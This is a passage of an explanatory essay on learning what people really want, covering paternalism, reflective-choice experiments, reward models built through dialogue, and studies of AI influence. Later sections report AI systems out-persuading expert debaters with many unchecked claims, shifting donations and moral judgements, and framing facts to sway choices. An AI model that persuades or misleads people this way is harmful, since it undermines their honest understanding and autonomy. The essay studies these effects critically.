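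But a person can also disown a good desire out of fear, as people long punished for a desire may do. Always deferring to her opinion of her desires would then remove the desire and keep the fear. Her opinion is good evidence of what she values, but it can rest on a false belief as easily as her desires can, so it needs the same scrutiny.

### Who decides that a belief is false

All these accounts allow someone to tell a person that she doesn't really want what she says she wants. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that people who claim to know another person's "real" self can use that claim to ignore her wishes or coerce her.

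Sasi, who has worked as a therapist for 13 years, gives an everyday example of a preference being dismissed as irrational in *You are not too “irrational” to know your preferences*. Ash wants ice cream because it will taste good. Bryce replies that sugar is unhealthy, that the money could buy malaria nets and that the wish is irrational. Sasi answers that a want is a feeling, so it can't be irrational in the way a belief can. Sasi argues that anyone who calls a person irrational should first show that they understand that person's goals, and then that they have information the person lacks about whether their actions will achieve those goals. Sasi also holds that "Because I don't want to" is always a sufficient reason to refuse something, even if the person refusing can't explain it further.

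According to a note on the post, false beliefs can still influence wants. Commenters doubt that the two are even that separate. One suggests that a sudden wish for a cigarette includes a prediction that smoking it will be good, even though the smoker may know the prediction is false. Another replies that the prediction is often correct for the next few minutes.

The silent employee shows where the post's advice is right and where it needs care. She wants to stay silent only to avoid humiliation, and wanting to avoid humiliation is not an error. Information about the risk therefore bears directly on her wish to stay silent. A colleague who tells her that people laughed at two of the last hundred remarks gives her information she can check, while calling her irrational tells her nothing about the risk.

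He could also be wrong. Suppose he thinks the risk is 2 percent, but it may be 60 percent, as she believes. If he makes her speak, she gains 1.8 if he is right and loses 4 if she is right. He would have to be at least 69 percent sure he was right (4 / 5.8) for making her speak to have a positive expected value by her own values, and that ignores how much she would mind being forced. Showing her the evidence would do her almost no harm even if he is mistaken.

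Yudkowsky argues that people, unlike superintelligent machines, should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at it and too inclined to interfere with others for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that, with exceptions such as the care of children. This rule will sometimes leave the friend with a false belief that more persistence could have corrected, but it doesn't rely on the helper being honest or well informed. It also allows for the possibility that the friend has understood the evidence and simply cares about something else.

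### Roles instead of preferences

All these accounts take some set of a person's preferences as the thing to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this is the wrong target for AI systems. They describe a "preferentist" approach made up of four ideas:

- people's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of their preferences
- rational agents maximise expected utility
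- a system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences
- a system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences

Correcting people's beliefs doesn't answer the main objections to this approach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. A utility function also has to rank every pair of options, but a person's values may not be measurable on one scale. Someone torn between caring for a parent and taking a job abroad may have no preference between the two, even after learning more facts. Preferences also change over time and between contexts, so it is unclear which wishes a system should satisfy when a person's earlier and later ones conflict. And expected utility theory requires only that preferences be consistent with each other, so it provides no way to judge which preferences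 are acceptable.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that each AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, negotiated and agreed on by the people it affects. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, much as people expect a doctor or an accountant to do the job well without obeying or second-guessing every wish. Many systems with different standards would take the place of one system pursuing the preferences of humanity as a whole. Learning a reward function would still suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on a single scale.

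For the silent employee, such a standard might require the assistant to tell her the true odds if she wanted to know them, keep what she said private, and never try to get her to speak up or stay silent without asking her first. The assistant could follow these rules without deciding whether her dread is mistaken. It would also do less damage if it had misread her, because she could correct it.

The proposal doesn't remove the need to understand what people want. A good assistant still has to decide what is worth telling the employee, so it needs some idea of what she believes and cares about. The negotiators can also be mistaken. If the Saudi husbands had agreed on a standard for an employment service before anyone told them what their neighbours thought, they might have accepted one that most of them privately opposed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a critical review and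 a research agenda, not as a decisive argument for any one thesis, and they leave much of the work of finding and agreeing on such standards undone.

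## Experiments that ask people to reflect

Nobody can directly observe what a person would prefer after correction and thought. Some researchers have tried to approximate this by asking people to choose, giving them a reason to think again, and recording what they then choose.

### Reconsidering a retirement plan

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 students at Cornell University to choose between hypothetical investments. Each paid a yearly income from age 65, and the only probabilities were 50 and 25 percent. Economists often use such choices to measure risk aversion, a person's willingness to give up some average income for more certainty. Benjamin and colleagues suspected many of the choices were mistakes.

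They presented the same investments in several ways. The table gives two presentations of one pair of plans.

| Presentation | Safer plan | Riskier plan |
|---|---|---|
| Two stages | Even chance of $150,000 or a second gamble, with an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000 | Even chance of two second gambles: $225,000 or $108,000, and $108,000 or $52,000 |
| One stage | 50% chance of $150,000, 25% of $108,000, 25% of $52,000 | 25% chance of $225,000, 50% of $108,000, 25% of $52,000 |

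Both rows describe the same plans, so a student who cares only about the money and the odds should choose the same plan in both. At first, students chose differently in 26 percent of such pairs.

After each student had made 37 choices, a computer looked for conflicts between them. It showed two conflicting choices on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose differently or whether the choices should be the same. A student who thought they should be the same then said which one she preferred. The computer also looked for circular choices, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and invited the student to rank the options. Students went through both steps twice. Two to four weeks later, 237 of them came back and did everything again.

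| | First choices | End of the second session |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between presentations, as a share of those possible | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Circular choices, as a share of those possible | 38.1% | 5.3% |
| Median number of conflicts per student | 6 | 1 |
| Students with no conflicts | 4.0% | 33.8% |

These students removed a conflict 46 percent of the time when the computer pointed it out, and a circle 73 percent of the time. One kind of conflict did not decline, and its rate stayed at about 14 percent. Some students made a different choice at age 50 depending on whether they had turned down a safe income at 35. Benjamin and colleagues think this may be a real preference for some people, who judge what they get against what they gave up. They tested a simple version of this idea, which predicts bolder choices after giving up the safe income, but about as many students became more cautious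 as became bolder.

### What happened to risk aversion

As the students reconsidered, they chose the riskier options about 0.4 percentage points more often at each stage. But when Benjamin and colleagues fitted a model that separates a person's attitude to risk from random errors, they found no clear change in the average attitude, while the variance of the errors fell by about 70 percent.

Both results can be true because the students were quite willing to take risks. Someone with their estimated average attitude would value an even chance of $150,000 or $72,000 about as much as a certain $106,000. If she chooses a certain $100,000 over that gamble, she has made a slip. When she makes fewer slips, she gambles more often, even though her attitude to risk hasn't changed. An observer who only counted her choices would think that reflection had made her more willing to take risks.

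This explanation depends on the model being correct, and the estimates of average risk aversion are noisy. Older people, who tend to be more cautious, might also respond differently.

### Insight or a wish to please

A student who sees her conflicting choices side by side may guess that the researchers want her to make them agree. Benjamin and colleagues tried to reduce this pressure by letting students keep both choices, swap both, or decline to rank the options. They also kept the principles simple enough that nobody had to explain or recommend them. About half of the pairs that students reviewed were placebos, in which the choices already agreed. The returning students changed only 1.9 percent of the placebo pairs.

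The placebos show that students did not change their answers just because someone asked about them. But a student who wanted to look consistent would also have left the placebo answers unchanged, so the comparison cannot separate insight from a wish to seem rational. Benjamin and colleagues admit that their wording may have added to the pressure, since students read that they had chosen one option "but" had chosen the other elsewhere. They suggest also asking people in future experiments whether they want to change a revised choice back.

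In 46 percent of their explanations for revising, students said they had made a mistake at first. In another 38 percent, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as signs that students accepted the principle and understood their preferences better. But the second explanation could equally describe a new preference that the questions had produced.

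The return visit provides better evidence. Students' first choices in the two sessions matched 68.1 percent of the time, and their final choices 72.2 percent. If students had removed conflicts at random, their final choices should not have matched more often than their first ones. But the gain is only four points, and nobody has checked whether the revised choices predict what students do with real money.

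The procedure also depends on finding a conflict. The silent employee with the false belief has none, because she overestimates the risk in the same way at every meeting. She could pass all of these tests without learning the true risk. The Cornell students were told the odds, so the experiment could correct only their reasoning, not false beliefs about the world.

### Reward models built through dialogue

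Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, use reflection to build a reward model for one person. Their system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, is a chatbot that asks her how an AI agent should behave. In their main example, she watches an agent pick apples and collect rubbish on a small grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner, and judges whether it acts respectfully. The dialogue has five steps:

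1. The system sorts recorded behaviour into groups and shows her a typical example from each.
2. She says whether the agent was respectful and explains why in a few sentences.
3. A language model guesses which features she is relying on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests others. She says whether they matter and can revise her explanations.
4. The system shows her the example it is least sure how to classify, and she explains that one too.
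5. The language model uses the whole conversation to judge new behaviour on her behalf.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes the same system and reports results from the same 30 people, so the two papers are one body of evidence. Twenty-one participants judged respect in the orchards, and the other nine decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. After the dialogue, everyone labelled 50 new cases, and the researchers used 20 of them to test the reward models.

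| Method | Respect: accuracy | Car crashes: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Language model using explanations without the reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Same kind of network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50 percent. Reflection improved on the plain language model in both tasks. The gain in the second task was 12 points, but with nine people the true gain could be anywhere from 4 to 27. The dialogue needed only four examples from each person in the first task and six in the second. In the second task, where people agreed more, the small networks did better with 30 labels.

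The comparison does not show that the dialogue uncovered what people already valued. The language model without reflection was given less of the conversation, so some of the gain may come from extra information. Participants also labelled the test cases only after the dialogue. If the chatbot had talked someone into a new idea of respect, she would have applied that idea in the test, and the reward model would have scored well for predicting it. This may have happened, since several participants said in interviews that the system's suggestions had led them to revise their definition or consider things they had not thought of, though others kept their original view. The researchers would have needed labels from before the dialogue as well to tell whether it had changed people's judgements.

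Neither paper describes a check on factual beliefs. The researchers explained the rules of each setting thoroughly beforehand, so that differences between people would reflect their opinions. The dialogue then drew out their reasons. Outside the laboratory, a reason often contains a factual claim. A labeller who rejects a safe medicine might explain that it makes most patients ill. The system would include her explanation in the reward model, which would reject the medicine too. Her explanation would at least let a developer find the error by looking up the risk.

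### When an AI leads the reflection

People may welcome an AI's help when they reflect. In *Reflection Before Action* (2025), participants reflected on a personal decision and mostly rated their reflection highly, yet 80 percent said they would like support from a conversational agent, mainly to find thoughts they had missed. But such an agent might persuade them of something false.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive AI systems are. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did,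 and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had made things up, and inaccurate claims were as closely linked as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

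A person who leaves such a conversation with a new opinion, feeling that she has learned something, may therefore have been corrected or misled, and she may be unable to tell which. The conversations can also change what people do. In another of the experiments, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

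Unlike a reflection assistant, these systems were told to persuade. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which by contrast were told to support their reasoning without recommending a decision or advocating any values. The others read a fixed list of considerations written by AI. Compared with the readers, people who had talked to any of the three systems gave more weight to personal interests relative to obligations to others. The shift was small to moderate and had almost disappeared by the next task. Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict who had shifted.

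An assistant can also affect people by pressing them to decide. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a randomised trial of a reflection agent, participants whose agent demanded more decisions ended with more doubt about their careers. This correlation weakened when the researchers left out the day with the most demands, and the agent may have pressed harder on people who were already unsure. Asked how the study had changed their view of themselves, participants described no change in about two thirds of their answers.

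### Telling correction from persuasion

A change of view that lasts seems more likely to be a correction than one that fades within the hour, but the effects of persuasion can last too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then argued for leniency if someone's rating was above the midpoint of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below. Among the people who returned about two weeks later, average ratings had changed as follows.

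| What the chatbot argued for | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

High and low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer twice, but Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled out this explanation. A mechanical rule determined which way the chatbot tried to move ratings, so its success is not evidence that the original ratings were mistaken. Even a change that corrects a mistake can fade. Within months, the Saudi husbands had forgotten part of what they had learned about their neighbours, although it was still true. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That drop alone does not show whether people had forgotten good information or stopped being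 influenced by bad information.

A second test is to give two groups the same arguments in opposite orders. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence makes no difference. Suppose the silent employee thinks the odds that her colleagues are hostile are 1.5 to 1. Meeting records divide those odds by 50, and a sarcastic email triples them. Her final odds are 1.5 × 3 / 50 = 0.09 to 1, whichever she sees first. If people who read the email last stay much more afraid than those who read it first, they are responding to the order as well as to the evidence. Benjamin and colleagues varied the order in which students first saw the different presentations, but they gave the students no arguments to reorder. A one-sided set of arguments could also pass this test, because it might mislead people equally in any order.

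Using several questioners helps to detect one-sided questioning. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots gave people the same accurate facts about defence spending but framed them in either pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. People tended to move towards the chatbot's position if its values matched theirs and away from it if the values clashed. So a questioner can influence people's conclusions without saying anything false. Experiments on consistent choice may have the same problem. Benjamin and colleagues recount that in 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against a standard principle of rational choice, and people found the arguments against it more convincing. In 2020, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck offered people such principles as rules they could adopt, without opposing arguments, and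 people accepted them about 85 percent of the time. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that the difference in design explains much of the difference in results.

Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, works out how choices should change if deliberation only makes one of two consequences more prominent. Every switch should improve that consequence and worsen the other, and as the emphasis increases, the person should never return to an option she has abandoned. Suppose the employee can stay silent, send a written comment or speak. A questioner who increasingly stresses being heard might move her from silence to writing to speaking, while one who increasingly stresses safety might move her the other way. Both sequences fit the predicted pattern, so we cannot tell from the pattern which questioner was right.

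Agreement between questioners is strong evidence only if they do not share a bias. The three chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested moved people in nearly the same direction. The chatbots may have reminded people of neglected personal interests, or they may share a bias. The evidence would be stronger if questioners who wanted opposite outcomes led people to the same conclusion.

All these tests need a comparison group, because people change without any guided reflection. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) reports that people's choices between risky options became more consistent during an experiment, with an index rising from 0.967 to 0.981 (1 is perfect consistency). Choosing can also change what people say they want. *Capturing Human Cognitive Styles with Language* (2025) repeats an earlier experiment in which people rated features such as salary and commuting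 time, chose between two jobs, and rated the features again. Their ratings tended to shift in favour of the job they had chosen. A researcher who asks people to reflect, choose and then report their values might therefore mistake an effect of choosing for an effect of reflection.

When the supposed error is factual, researchers can also check whether behaviour changes by the right amount. Suppose an AI persuades the silent employee that the risk of humiliation is 0.3, half her earlier estimate. Given her values, the softmax rule with β = 1 predicts that she will then speak at about 27 percent of meetings. If she starts speaking at nearly all of them, the new estimate cannot explain it, and the conversation has probably changed how much she wants to speak or how much she minds being laughed at. Researchers must know her values beforehand to make this check, perhaps from the anonymous comments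 and her choices at known risks. The check also cannot detect a false estimate that she believes and acts on sensibly, so someone has to count how often people really laugh.
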